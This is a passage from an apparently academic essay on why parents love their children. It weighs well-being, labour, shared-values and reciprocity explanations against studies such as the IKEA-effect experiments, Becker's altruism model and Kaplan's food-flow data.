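Lauinger proposes that parenthood can affect four parts of a parent's well-being. The first is affect, meaning pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which he suspects are unpleasant on balance for most parents of children under about two. The second is friendship, in a broad sense that includes any deep personal relationship. Parents gain a close bond with their child but often lose time with each other and with their friends. The third is accomplishment. Parents can gain it through their children, as Lauinger's wife did when she taught their five-year-old to read, but many give up part of a career, as his mother did when she settled for general practice instead of paediatrics. The fourth is perspective, or having thoughts and feelings in line with what really matters. Lauinger says that he worries less about his publications when he is with his daughters,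 but that some parents lose perspective by becoming obsessed with a child's success at school or in sport.

Lauinger uses this framework to answer Gilbert's charge that parents are under an illusion when they say parenthood is rewarding. The charge depends on the assumption that only pleasant feelings make a life go well. If so, a father who often feels tired and irritable with his children but says he is better off for having them must be mistaken. If close relationships and accomplishments are also good for him in themselves, he may be right. White and Dolan's results fit this view, since people found time with children less pleasant than watching television but more rewarding. Lauinger doesn't claim that every parent gains overall, and his framework has no way to add up the gains and losses.

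Levitan (2026), in *The Objective Value of Childrearing*, makes the stronger claim that raising a child, whether or not the parent gave birth to it, is part of a good life and not merely a cause of one. She argues that it makes a parent's life "richer but not necessarily happier". In her view, its value lies mainly in the intimate relationship between parent and child, which involves vulnerability, patience and selflessness. She thinks these are good for parents whether or not they enjoy them.

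A natural objection is that some people's lives get worse when they have children. Levitan considers a mother whose child's illness leaves her poor and broken in spirit. She says the relationship may still have been good for the mother in itself, even though its effects left her worse off on balance. This is consistent, but it means that no amount of misery among parents could count against Levitan's view. She supports the view partly by pointing out that most parents who lose the bond with a child will do almost anything to restore it. A hedonist would say that they are trying to end the pain of losing it.

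Levitan also discusses whether parents must want to raise a child for it to be good for them. In one of her examples, Emma doesn't want children but has one, and being a mother gives her new desires. Levitan concedes that someone who dislikes children may not be better off for raising them, but maintains that people who have a close bond with their child are generally better off for having it. A long-term study reported in Kurier's *Mental Health Kinderlosigkeit und die Frage nach Sinn* (2026) suggests that wanting children matters for childless people too. Whether childlessness troubled them depended less on their circumstances than on how important they thought parenthood was.

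Even if Lauinger and Levitan are right about what parents gain, it doesn't follow that parents raise children in order to gain it. An egoist who isn't a hedonist could accept everything in the surveys, including the evidence on meaning, and say that parents put up with the strain because they want meaningful lives for themselves. But this explanation has trouble accounting for selflessness, one of the goods on Levitan's list. A mother who gave up sleep for her son only to enrich her own life would not be selfless, so she could gain this good only if she also cared about him for his own sake.

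## Labour investment as an explanation of parental love

Even if children don't make their parents happier on average, parents spend years feeding, washing and comforting them, and this work may be part of the reason they love them. People who say so can mean several things:

- Work causes love. A father who walks his crying daughter up and down every night comes to love her partly because he does it.
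- Work justifies love, or gives the father a right to go on being her parent.
- Love is a return on work already spent. The father loves his daughter because otherwise he would have nothing to show for all those nights.

Suppose the father learns that he misremembered, and that his wife got up on most of those nights. If he loved his daughter as a return on his work, he should now love her a little less, since he has less to recover. If the nights he did get up caused him to love her, the discovery need not change how much he loves her. If he and his wife separate, he may have a weaker claim to custody than he thought, however much he loves his daughter.

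### Aristotle on benefactors, craftsmen and mothers

Aristotle discusses work and love in Book 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks why benefactors seem to love the people they have helped more than those people love them. He rejects most people's explanation, which compares the benefactor to a creditor who wants his debtor to stay safe so that the loan can be repaid. He argues that a creditor has no friendly feeling for his debtor and only wants his money, whereas benefactors love the people they have helped even if those people will never be of any use to them.

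Aristotle compares benefactors to craftsmen. A craftsman loves what he has made more than it would love him if it came to life, and poets dote on their poems as if they were their children. His explanation is that everyone loves existing, and that we exist by being active. What someone has made is in a sense the maker in action, because it makes actual what he was only capable of before. So the maker loves it because he loves his own existence.

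Aristotle adds that people love things more when they have worked for them. Those who made their own money love it more than those who inherited it. He says mothers are fonder of their children than fathers are, both because they go through more pain in giving birth and because they know better that the children are their own. These two reasons lead to different predictions about an adoptive mother, who knows that she didn't bear her son but may do all the work of raising him. She should love him as much as any other mother does if work matters, but less if certainty about descent does.

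It is hard to say how selfish this kind of love is. A mother's love of her own existence may simply cause her to care about her son, in which case she may want him to do well for his own sake. Or she may value him as a continuation of herself, in which case she should be disappointed if he dropped everything she had taught him and flourished anyway. Aristotle doesn't discuss such a case, but he says that benefactors love people who are of no use to them, which fits the first reading better.

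### What people will pay for things they made

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) tested whether people value things more when they have made them. In the first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain IKEA storage box or inspected a pre-assembled one, and then bid for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and only those who had bid at least that much bought the box, at the drawn price. Nobody could therefore gain by bidding more or less than the box was worth to them.

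The other experiments used origami (106 people), small Lego sets (118) and storage boxes again (39). The average bids were:

| What people bid on | Bid for their own | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Storage box they had assembled | $0.78 | $0.48, from people given an assembled box |
| Origami they had folded | $0.23 | $0.05, from other people for the same origami |
| Lego set they had built | $0.84 | $0.42, for a partner's set |
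| Lego set they had built and taken apart | $0.43 | $0.29, for a partner's set |
| Lego set they received already built | $0.32 | $0.26, for a partner's set |
| Storage box they had finished | $1.46 | $0.59, from people told to stop two steps early |

The people who folded the origami valued it almost as highly as other people valued origami by experts, for which the average bid was 27 cents. They also seem to have believed their origami was worth what they bid. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid an average of 19 cents for their own paper cranes and guessed that a typical student would bid 21 cents.

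In the Lego experiment, people who built a set and then took it apart handled it longer than those who only built it, but bid much less for it. Norton and colleagues conclude that work increases liking only when it succeeds, and that handling time does not explain the increase. The evidence from the unfinished boxes is less clear, because an unfinished box is also a slightly worse product.

Other researchers have found the same effect but disagree about its cause. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found that people would pay more for things they had assembled, and attributed this to a feeling of ownership. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, had children at a science museum stick foam pieces onto a monster. Five- and six-year-olds liked the monster they had built more than an identical one, but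 three- and four-year-olds showed no clear preference. The older children valued their own monster more even when they knew it would stay on the museum wall, which counts against ownership as the whole explanation.

Marsh and colleagues also varied the amount of work. Some children attached ten pieces of a monster and others attached only the last five, but this made no difference to how much they valued it. If the same were true of parents, a mother who had done twice as much for her daughter would not necessarily love her more. But we can't conclude that fifteen years of work would have no more effect than five, because building a monster took about a minute and a half in the earlier experiments, and the researchers admit that the children may have found it fun.

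Marsh and colleagues hypothesise that children start to treat the things they make as part of themselves, but this still needs testing. The idea is close to Aristotle's view that the maker exists in what he has made.

### From storage boxes to children

These results may not apply to parents. The experiments measured what people would pay, and someone can pay more for a box without wanting anything for the box's sake, since nothing is good or bad for a box. A builder would presumably swap his box for an identical one plus a dollar, but hardly any parent would swap a child for an identical child, however much money came with the trade.

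The need to finish the work is an even bigger difference, because parents never finish a child the way one finishes a box, though they do have small successes, such as getting a baby to sleep. A couple might look after a son with a fatal illness for three years, knowing that he will not recover. If work led to love only when it succeeded, they should love him less than parents of healthy children love theirs, which nobody expects.

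Unlike a box, a child also responds to the person caring for her. When a father feeds his daughter, he finds out what she likes, sees her calm down and becomes the person she looks for. Any of these might make him love her, even if the effort itself had no effect. Ordinary family life doesn't separate the work of raising a child from getting to know her, as the Lego experiment separated making something from handling it.

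### Reminding parents what children cost

Eibach and Mock (2011), in *Idealizing parenthood to rationalize parental investments*, studied parents directly. They started from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs or choices conflict, and often change a belief to relieve the discomfort. A mother who thinks about how much her children have cost may feel uneasy about her choice to have them, and may feel better if she decides that nothing is more rewarding than being a parent.

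In their first study, 80 parents read an official estimate that a middle-income family in the northeastern United States spends $193,680 on raising a child to eighteen. Half of them also read that grown-up children often support their ageing parents. According to Time's *Kid Crazy*, all the parents then rated how far they agreed with eight statements, including one that non-parents are more likely to be depressed than parents. Those who had read only about the costs agreed more with statements that idealised parenthood.

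The researchers also asked the parents whether they felt uneasy or bothered, either before or after giving them a chance to idealise parenthood. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood*, parents who had read only about the costs felt worse than the others if they were asked before, but the bad feelings were gone if they were asked after. This is what we would expect if idealising parenthood relieves the discomfort.

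The second study had 60 parents and added a group who read nothing about costs or benefits. Parents who read only about the costs said they enjoyed time with their children more, and planned to spend more of their leisure time with them, than parents in the other groups.

This is the best evidence that parents love their children because of what they have spent on them, but it is quite limited. The first study measured opinions about parenthood in general, and a father could think that parents are happier than other people while being cold to his own son. The second study is more relevant, but its groups averaged only about 20 parents, and it measured what parents planned to do rather than what they did. The children in the first study were about eight years old on average, so their parents had yet to spend much of the $193,680. The parents may have been preparing themselves for future costs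 as well as justifying past ones.

Reading one page can change how a parent describes her feelings that afternoon, but she presumably loved her children before she read it. The results do give another reason to distrust general questions about how much parents enjoy their children, since the answers depend partly on what they have just been thinking about.

### Gopnik on why carers love

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that care produces love more directly. In *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, Gopnik (2023) says of the people we look after that "we love them because we care for them", rather than the other way round. She argues that the brain and hormone mechanisms of care evolved in mammalian mothers, and that the act of caring can also activate them in fathers, grandparents and unrelated adults. A father who changes his daughter's nappies might therefore become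 attached to her without ever thinking about the effort he has put in.

Taken literally, Gopnik's claim makes it hard to see why anyone starts caring for a child. A couple who adopt may spend years on interviews and paperwork before they meet their son. They don't yet know who he is, so they can't be doing this out of love for him, but they do want a child to love. Other people may start out of duty, or because a baby is crying and nobody else is there. After that, love and care probably strengthen each other, because someone who has grown fond of a child will usually do more for it.

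When asked for evidence in Social Science Bites' *Alison Gopnik on Care* (2024), Gopnik cited research on gay men who had adopted babies. She said the men show exactly the same brain changes as mothers, just from holding and looking after the baby. The research only partly supports this claim.

The main study is *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, by Abraham, Hendler and colleagues (2014). They scanned 89 first-time parents as they watched videos of themselves with their infants. The parents were in three groups: mothers who were the main caregiver, heterosexual fathers who were the secondary caregiver, and gay fathers raising a baby without a mother. The mothers had more activity in areas that process emotion, including the amygdala, while the heterosexual fathers had more in areas that help people understand others, including the superior temporal sulcus. In the gay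 fathers, the amygdala was as active as in the mothers, and the superior temporal sulcus was as active as in the heterosexual fathers. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had a stronger connection between these two areas.

Some of the gay fathers were their baby's genetic father, and others had adopted. According to *Disentangling the Effect of Sex and Caregiving Role*, the two groups did not differ in behaviour, brain activity or oxytocin. This fits the view that care matters more than genes, though a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

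The researchers scanned each parent at only one stage of parenthood, however, so the study can't show that care changed anyone's brain. Men who already respond strongly to babies may choose to spend more time with them. HealthDay's *Dad's brain becomes more 'maternal' when he's primary caregiver* (2014) says that heterosexual men who are the main caregivers would also need testing. Ruth Feldman, one of the researchers, told HealthDay that oxytocin levels were about the same in all the parents, including those who did most of the care. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* notes that few researchers have used the same design since.

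Researchers have learned more about cause and effect by studying the same men over time. In *Neural plasticity in fathers of human infants*, Kim, Rigo and colleagues scanned 16 fathers in the weeks after their baby's birth and again a few months later. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* reports that grey matter volume had increased in several areas, including the hypothalamus, amygdala and striatum, and decreased in others. The review also describes a study by Cárdenas and colleagues that followed 38 fathers from before the birth and found changes in the brain's wiring afterwards. Looking after the baby could have caused these changes, but so could new fathers' lost sleep, extra worry or reduced time with friends.

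The evidence on hormones has the same problem. *The Paternal Transition Entails Neuroanatomic Adaptations* reports that fathers who spend more time each day with their children have lower testosterone. Perhaps childcare lowers it, or perhaps men with less testosterone are more willing to stay at home. In a study published in 2011, Lee Gettler and his colleagues followed 624 young men in the Philippines for over four years. Those who became fathers had started with high testosterone, which then fell sharply. So fathers' lower levels are not just a result of which men have children, though the fall in testosterone does not show that these men grew to love their children.

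If the amount of care a parent gives determined how the parent feels, main caregivers should also feel different from their partners. *Parental positive affect and negative affect in same- and different-sex parent families* found no association between parents' positive or negative affect and their caregiving role. This doesn't refute Gopnik, because a parent can love a child deeply and still be in a bad mood after a day alone with him. But it suggests that brain differences between main and secondary caregivers can exist without differences in feeling.

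### Love at birth

Some parents love their baby within minutes of the birth, when they have hardly begun to look after it. A mother has already been through pregnancy and labour, which Aristotle would count as work. But a father may have done very little and still be overjoyed. Even if he loves his daughter more when she is five, his work can't explain why he loved her on the first day.

Other parents feel little for their baby at first. In 1980, Kay Robson and Ramesh Kumar reported that about 40% of first-time mothers remembered feeling mainly indifferent when they first held their baby. Most came to feel affection within a week, which fits Gopnik's view, since a week with a newborn involves a great deal of care.

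Robson and Kumar's results are less favourable to the idea that suffering for a baby makes a mother love it. Mothers were more often indifferent to their babies if staff had artificially broken their waters and they had also had either a very painful labour or a large dose of a painkiller. If mothers loved their babies to justify the pain, we would expect the opposite. Exhaustion and drugs may have hidden such an effect, but the study found no sign of one.

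### Babies switched in hospital

When parents take home the wrong baby, they put the work of parenting into a child who is not genetically theirs instead of the one who is. In 1994, a clinic in Cannes put two newborn girls with jaundice in the same incubator and then gave each to the wrong mother. Sophie Serrano raised one of them, Manon. Ten years later, DNA tests showed that Manon was not her daughter. The two families met, but each kept the girl they had raised, and the families eventually drifted apart. Serrano has said publicly that blood ties do not make a family.

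Serrano's love for Manon clearly survived the discovery. This is hard to explain if parents love a child only because they believe it is genetically theirs. But it doesn't show that the work of raising Manon made the difference, because Serrano had also known her for ten years and been loved by her. The decision to keep the girls where they were is also weak evidence about the parents' motives. A mother would refuse to send a ten-year-old to live with strangers whether she cared only about her daughter's welfare or couldn't bear to lose her.

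The case of Ernest and Regina Twigg is harder for the labour explanation. Their nine-year-old daughter Arlena died of a heart defect in 1988, after tests had shown that she was not genetically theirs. They traced their biological daughter, Kimberly Mays, to Florida, where another man had raised her, and went to court for the right to see her. Regina had carried Kimberly for nine months, but Ernest had done nothing for her and still wanted her in his life. A defender of the labour explanation could say that he didn't yet love Kimberly, and that he was grieving for Arlena and wanted a daughter. That may be right, but it still means that people can want a particular child very much before they have done any work for that child.

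### Nannies, nurses and parental rights

Gopnik's other evidence comes from paid carers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, badly paid nursing home workers risked their lives to keep looking after residents. When interviewers asked why, the workers often named a particular resident, saying they couldn't abandon old Mr Smith. Their work could not succeed in the way assembling a box does, because many residents were never going to get better. So if caring for Mr Smith made them love him, it did so without the success that Norton and colleagues thought necessary.

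We can't tell from these interviews how common such attachments are. Workers who felt nothing for the residents were probably more likely to leave before anyone could interview them. Many nannies and nurses do years of conscientious work without coming to love everyone they look after.

Paid care could also help decide between Gopnik's explanation and the one based on dissonance. Suppose two women spend the same hours on the same tasks with the same toddler, one for a good wage and the other unpaid. The paid woman already has a good reason for the work, so she has less need to persuade herself that the child is wonderful. If dissonance produces love, she should become less fond of him than the unpaid woman does. If the care itself produces love, the wage should make no difference. Comparing mothers with nannies wouldn't settle this, because they differ in much more than pay.

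A rich couple may leave nearly all the work of raising their son to a nanny and still love him more than she does. The couple could count earning the money that pays her as work on their son, but then almost anything a parent does would count, and the labour explanation would no longer clearly predict who will love him most.

Nannies raise a different problem for the philosopher Joseph Millum's theory of parental rights. In *How Do We Acquire Parental Rights?* (2010), he argues that people acquire these rights by doing parental work. Those who have been raising a child successfully may therefore continue and exclude others, and a genetic tie alone gives nobody a right. On this theory, Serrano had a right to keep raising Manon. The theory may also seem to give a nanny a share in the rights, though one can answer that she agreed to work on the parents' behalf for a wage.

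Even if Millum is right, his theory doesn't explain why parents love their children. A cold father who did all the feeding and bathing could have a stronger claim to his son than a devoted father who spent the same years in hospital would have to his.

### Whether the work pays off in pleasure

Even if caring for a daughter causes her father to love her, he need not love her for the sake of pleasure, because the origin of a desire doesn't determine its aim. Garson's reinforcement hedonist would say that the work must sometimes have been enjoyable, or his love would have faded. This could be true, but the labour experiments only weakly support it. They show that people value a thing more after making it, and Norton and colleagues suggest that feeling competent contributes to this. The experiments didn't test whether the higher value lasts only as long as the good feeling does.

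Dissonance looks more like pleasure-seeking, because on that theory parents idealise parenthood to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, though they don't do so deliberately. A mother who knew she was calling her children a joy only to stop worrying about money would find it hard to believe herself. The process also explains parents' belief about how rewarding children are, which is different from a desire for a particular child's welfare.

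A hedonist could claim that a father loves his daughter only because it would be painful to think he had wasted so much on her. Suppose a rich aunt repaid everything he has spent, and a doctor restored all the sleep he has lost. If the hedonist is right, the father should now care less about what happens to his daughter, because he has no sacrifice left to justify. If he cares as much as before, the need to justify his sacrifice is not what keeps him caring about her now, even if he once had that need.

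## Shared values and reciprocity as explanations of parental love

A father would probably go on loving his daughter even if he got back all the money he had spent and the sleep he had lost raising her, so these sacrifices probably don't explain his love. Anyone who doubts that he loves her for her own sake therefore needs another explanation. One is that he sees himself in her and wants the things he cares about to outlast him. Another is that he expects something in return, such as money, company or help when he is old.

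Like labour, shared values and reciprocity could each be a cause of a father's love or its aim. It also matters which part of his love we are trying to explain, because a good explanation of why he loves one child more than another may not explain why he came to love either of them, or why he still does after thirty years.

### Children as other selves

In *Book 8* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that parents love their children as they love themselves, because a child is a sort of other self with a separate existence. Children love their parents as the people they come from. He gives three reasons for the difference between the two kinds of love:

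- Parents know better than their children do that the children are theirs.
- A product belongs to its producer, as a tooth or a hair belongs to the person it grew on, but the producer belongs to the product less or not at all.
- Parents love their children from birth, while children need time and some understanding before they can love their parents.

Aristotle explains parents' love for their children by the fact that the children come from them, much as he explains a craftsman's love for what he has made. He doesn't say that a child is an "other self" because it resembles the parent or shares the parent's values. He mentions shared upbringing and similar characters when he explains why brothers get on. Since his explanation of parental love doesn't depend on such similarities, he can say that this love starts at birth, when a baby has no character to share.

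The fact that children come from their parents can't fully explain parental love, because people don't love everything that comes from them, such as their cut hair. It also can't explain why adoptive parents love their children, or why a mother is closer to one of her two sons when both come from her. At most, Aristotle explains how love starts in parents who believe that a child is biologically theirs.

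Aristotle doesn't make this love selfish either. A man who loves his daughter as he loves himself wants her to do well just as he wants to do well himself, without a further purpose. An egoist would have to add that whatever is good for her is also good for him, but Aristotle's remark about separate existence suggests that it need not be.

### Hutcheson on parts and likeness

Hutcheson considers three ways of deriving a parent's love from self-love. The first is that parents share their children's interests, as merchants do when they pool their money and send one partner abroad to manage it. If he prospers, they all gain. But the merchants' contract gives them a common interest whether or not they like each other. A mother isn't hungry when her son is. His hunger troubles her only because she loves him, so their shared interest can't be what causes her love.

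The second suggestion is that children are parts of their parents. Hutcheson replies that they aren't parts in the way a leg is, because parents can't feel their children's sensations. If the point is that a child's body formed from its parents' bodies, the same is true of a maggot that breeds in someone's blood, which people at the time believed could happen. He concludes that a child becomes part of a parent only metaphorically, through the parent's love.

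In a later addition to the text, Hutcheson considers the suggestion that parents love their own likeness in their children. He says two things are alike when they fall under the same general idea, so a man is also like other people's children, and in some respects like an angel or an animal. If we naturally love whatever is like us, and love it more the more it resembles us in good qualities, then our love can extend to everyone. Hutcheson is happy for his opponents to call this self-love, since it aims at other people's good.

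His best point is that being like someone is different from being that person. If a father wants his son to be happy because the boy has his sense of humour, the resemblance is his reason for caring, but the happiness he wants is still his son's.

The objection that everyone resembles everyone else is less convincing, because resemblance comes in degrees and most children resemble their parents more than strangers do. But a defender of the likeness theory must then explain cases where a stranger's child is more like the father than his own child is. Suppose a short-tempered man who plays chess has a placid daughter who is bored by games, while the boy next door is short-tempered and plays chess. If likeness decided whom the man loved, he would love the boy more. He may enjoy the boy's company, but he is unlikely to want the boy in place of his daughter.

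Likeness might still affect how much parents do for the children they have. In 2009, Alexandra Alvergne and her colleagues reported that fathers in rural Senegal invested more in children whose faces and smell resembled their own. Resemblance may have mattered only as a cue that a child was genetically theirs, so the study doesn't show that the fathers valued likeness itself.

### Paying to pass on one's values

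In 2000 and 2001, the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed a model of how parents pass on values such as a religion. Parents in the model care about their children but have what Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy", meaning that they try to imagine how good their child's life will be but can judge it only by their own preferences. A devout mother therefore thinks her son would be worse off without religion, even if he would be perfectly content.

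In the model, parents choose how much effort to put into passing on a value, for instance by paying for a religious school. Call this effort *d*, and let it equal the chance that the upbringing works directly. If it doesn't work, the child copies someone picked at random from the wider population. If a fraction *q* of the population shares the parents' value, the chance that the child ends up with it is

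*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

Suppose that parents count a child who shares their value as 10 points better off than one who doesn't, and that they lose 10*d*² points by making effort *d*. A little more effort raises *P* at the rate 1 − *q*, so parents gain 10(1 − *q*) points and lose 20*d* points per unit of added effort. They do best where the gain equals the loss, at *d* = (1 − *q*)/2.

| Share of the population with the parents' value | Effort the parents choose | Chance that the child shares the value | Chance if the parents made no effort |
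|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 50.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 90.5% | 90% |

Parents in a small minority try hardest to pass on their values, because their children are less likely to learn them from neighbours. This helps to explain how small religious groups can last for centuries among much larger ones. In 2004, Bisin, Verdier and Giorgio Topa fitted a version of the model to survey data on marriage and religion in the United States. They concluded that Protestants, Catholics and Jews strongly prefer to have children who share their religion, and that they make real sacrifices to achieve this.

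The 10 points could reflect two different motives. A father who is a violinist may pay for his daughter's lessons because he believes that a life with music is better for her, or because he wants another violinist in the family, whether or not it benefits her. He would pay for the lessons in either case, so we can't infer his motive from the payment. We could learn more if he became convinced that she would be miserable as a musician. A father who wanted her to have a good life would stop the lessons, while one who wanted to continue himself in her would be tempted to carry on.

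Bisin and Verdier assume that parents care how their children's lives go. Their model explains what they will try to give their children, and isn't meant to explain where the parents' concern comes from.

Some parents also have better empathy than the parents in the model. Gopnik argues that caring for someone means recognising that their goals differ from ours, and may even conflict with ours, but still helping them get what they need to pursue those goals. She thinks the point of being a parent is to turn someone who can't make decisions into someone who can. An atheist who drives his teenage daughter to church every Sunday is helping her pursue a goal he thinks is mistaken. We can fit him into the model only by adding a separate preference for letting her decide, which has little to do with whether she shares his values.

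### Babies and rebels

Parents can't love a newborn for its values, because it doesn't have any. The values they hope it will have don't fully explain their love either, because parents who learn that their baby will die within a year, or will never understand what a value is, usually still feel they have reason to love it.

Mandeville claims that parents' love starts weak and grows. Hutcheson replies that mothers report strong love from the very first, but he thinks Mandeville is partly right about the growth, and that it supports Hutcheson's own case. When a child begins to think and feel for others, her parents can see her as a moral agent and love her more for it, though they gain nothing by it. They are still working for her and never intend to get their money back except in extreme need. So developing a character may well make a child's parents love her more, whether or not her character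 is like theirs.

Grown children who reject their parents' values provide a better test, because we know the values differ. In *Estrangement Between Mothers and Adult Children* (2015), Megan Gilligan, Jill Suitor and Karl Pillemer studied 561 older American mothers with a total of 2,013 adult children. About 11% of the mothers were estranged from at least one child. Estrangement was much more likely when the mother thought the child's values differed from hers. Whether the child had broken serious social norms, for example by committing a crime, did not predict estrangement. In interviews, mothers described being cut off from children who had violated a value the mothers held especially dear.

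This supports the idea that shared values matter, and strikingly, they mattered more than crime. But if each of those mothers was estranged from one child, only about 3% of the children were estranged, and surely far more adult children than that disagree with their mothers about religion, politics or how to live. The researchers also had only the mothers' opinions of how similar their values were to their children's. A mother who hasn't spoken to her son for two years may exaggerate their differences because of the quarrel.

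Estrangement often ends, too. In a 2023 study using a long-running American survey, Rin Reczek, Lawrence Stacey and Mieke Beth Thomeer found that 6% of adult children had been estranged from their mother at some point, and 26% from their father. By the end of the survey, 81% of those estranged from their mother and 69% of those estranged from their father were back in touch. It seems more likely that many had got used to the disagreement than that their values had converged.

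More basically, these studies measured contact, not love. Either person can end contact, and often the child does. In a study of nearly 900 estranged parents and adult children from different families, Kristen Carr and her colleagues found that parents tended to blame the child's partner or the child's sense of entitlement, while children tended to say that the parent was toxic or had never accepted them. A father may keep writing for years to a daughter who has stopped answering. We wouldn't say that he has stopped loving her, even though he has lost her company and she has rejected much of what he believes.

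Shared values don't explain how parental love starts. Love doesn't need them to last either, since most parents keep loving their teenagers even when they disagree about values. Shared values may explain some of the difference in how close a mother feels to each of her adult children.

### Becker's altruistic parent

The best-known economic theory of the family treats parents as altruists, although people who think parents love their children for a return often use economic terms. The American economist Gary Becker set out the theory in a 1974 article and in *A Treatise on the Family* (1981). In his model, a parent ranks outcomes partly by her own consumption and partly by how well off her child is, and divides her money between herself and her child accordingly.

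For example, suppose a mother earns 100, her grown-up son earns 20, and she prefers to consume twice as much as he does. Together they have 120, so she keeps 80 and gives him 20, which brings him up to 40. If his income falls by 9, they have 111 between them. She then keeps 74 and gives him 26, so he has 37, which is only 3 less than before because she gives him 6 more.

Becker concluded from this that even a completely selfish son has a reason to treat an altruistic mother well, as long as she decides on her gift after he has acted and is still giving him something. Economists call this the rotten kid theorem. Suppose the son could make 6 for himself by doing something that costs his mother 12. Their total would fall from 120 to 114. She would then give him less, and he would end up with 38 instead of 40.

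Becker's theory predicts that if we take a dollar from a son and give it to his mother, she will give him exactly one dollar more, because their combined income hasn't changed. In 1997, Joseph Altonji, Fumio Hayashi and Laurence Kotlikoff tested this with American data on parents who were giving money to their children. They estimated that parents would give back less than 13 cents of the dollar.

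This finding is strong evidence against the exact theory, but weaker evidence against the idea that parents care about their children for the children's own sake. A mother may not know that her son has lost a dollar. She may want him to manage by himself, or feel that she can't help him without giving the same to his sister. Each of these would weaken the link between his income and her gifts without making her selfish.

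The main rival to altruism is the theory that parents give their children money as payment for something, such as visits, help around the house or good behaviour. If a son gets richer, an altruistic mother gives him less because he needs it less, but a mother who is paying for his time may have to give more because his time is now worth more to him. In a 1987 study, the economist Donald Cox found that among people who received money from relatives, those with higher incomes received larger amounts, and he took this as support for the exchange theory. But parents who help with a deposit on a house would produce the same pattern, since children need a good salary to get a mortgage.

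Neither theory explains how love begins. Becker assumes from the start that a mother's preferences include concern for her son, and can represent its strength by how much of her money she wants him to have. His theory doesn't depend on whether she wants him to be well off for his own sake or for the pleasure of seeing it.

### Do children visit for the inheritance?

In *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985), Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers proposed that parents use their wills to influence their children. A parent keeps her wealth in forms she can leave to others and makes each child's share depend on how that child behaves. Suppose a widow has 100 to leave to two sons, and each would give up 30 to avoid visiting her every week. If she splits the money equally whatever they do, neither visits. If she instead cuts out a son who stays away and leaves everything to his brother, each risks losing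 50 to save 30, so both visit.

The threat of disinheritance doesn't work with an only child, because he knows that his mother has nobody else she wants to leave the money to. Bernheim and colleagues therefore used a survey of older Americans to compare families of different sizes. Children with siblings visited and telephoned more when their parents had more wealth to leave, but only children didn't. Pensions, which stop when the parent dies, showed no similar link with visits. The researchers concluded that parents often use bequests to pay for services.

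Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, used a different American survey and found that the link between wealth and attention was not robust once she accounted more fully for the characteristics of parents and children. Wealthy parents differ from poor ones in many ways that could affect visits, including health, how far away their children live and how much schooling the children had.

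Neither altruism nor exchange easily explains how parents divide their estates. In 1996, Mark Wilhelm found in American estate tax records that about 69% of parents with more than one child left them exactly equal shares. A parent who is altruistic in Becker's sense should leave more to the poorer child, and a parent who uses bequests to reward visits should leave more to the more attentive one. Bernheim and colleagues can answer that the threat of a smaller share may work so well that the parent never has to carry it out, as when a widow's two sons are both dutiful. But it would be odd if the threat had worked that well in seven families in ten, and a simpler explanation is that most parents think equal shares are fair.

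Many bequests may be unintended. People save in case they live to ninety-five, and some die at eighty with money left over. In 1987, the economist Michael Hurd found that retired Americans with children spent their wealth at least as fast as those without. We would expect parents to spend more slowly if they were holding on to money to leave it to their children or to keep them visiting.

Even if the strategic theory is right about wills, it explains parental love poorly. The widow could spend her 100 on a cheerful companion who would come every day. If she would rather have one dull visit a week from her son, she already cares about him in particular, and that is why she values his visits. Gopnik points out that one unit of care can't be swapped for another, as equivalent goods can.

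A parent who cared for a child only to secure a return would also behave differently from most parents. Hutcheson imagines a man whom the law forces to be guardian to someone he has no regard for. He would do enough to stay out of trouble, but wouldn't care whether his efforts did the other person any good. Similarly, a mother who wanted only support in her old age would do enough for her son to make him able and willing to provide it. She would have no reason to care about any unhappiness he hid from her, as long as he still supported her.

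### Who feeds whom

The Australian demographer John Caldwell argued in the 1970s that parents in traditional societies have many children because wealth flows upwards, from the young to the old. On his theory, families become smaller when the flow reverses and children start to cost more than they bring in. If he is right, for most of history parents may have had a good material reason to value their children.

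In 1994, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan tested this among the Ache, who had lived as hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, and the Machiguenga and Piro, who farm, fish and hunt in Peru. He estimated how much food people of each age produced and ate. In all three groups, children ate more than they produced until around their late teens. Older people kept producing more than they ate and gave the rest to younger relatives, rather than living off their children's surplus.

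Gopnik notes that chimpanzees gather as much food as they eat by age seven, while human children in foraging societies can't feed themselves until they are at least fifteen.

To illustrate the size of the debt, suppose that for eighteen years a child eats 1,000 calories a day more than she produces, or about 6.6 million calories in total. To return that much during her parents' last fifteen years, she would have to give them 1,200 calories a day, which is over half of what one old person eats. By then she would also have children of her own who need the food more.

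Children can give their parents more than food. Older children look after younger ones, and a grown son may bring water to a father who is too ill to get up. Such help can be worth far more than the calories involved, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even though most people pay in more than they get back. Kaplan's results also come from only three peoples. But they make it hard to claim that parents have usually received more from their children than they gave them.

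The reciprocity theory also predicts the wrong timing for parental love. If parents loved their children for the sake of later help, they should love them least as babies and more as they approached working age. The mother of a fourteen-year-old has already put in most of the effort and resources needed to raise her child, and may get some years of useful help. The mother of a newborn still has all of that effort ahead of her, and in a place where many babies die she may well never get help in return.

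### When children stopped earning

In the nineteenth century, many American children worked in factories, on farms or in the street, and handed their wages to their parents. By the 1930s, because of laws on child labour and compulsory schooling, most children cost their parents money and brought none in. In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that Americans came to treat children as beyond price during these decades. If parents had valued children for their wages, we would expect them to have valued children less once the wages stopped.

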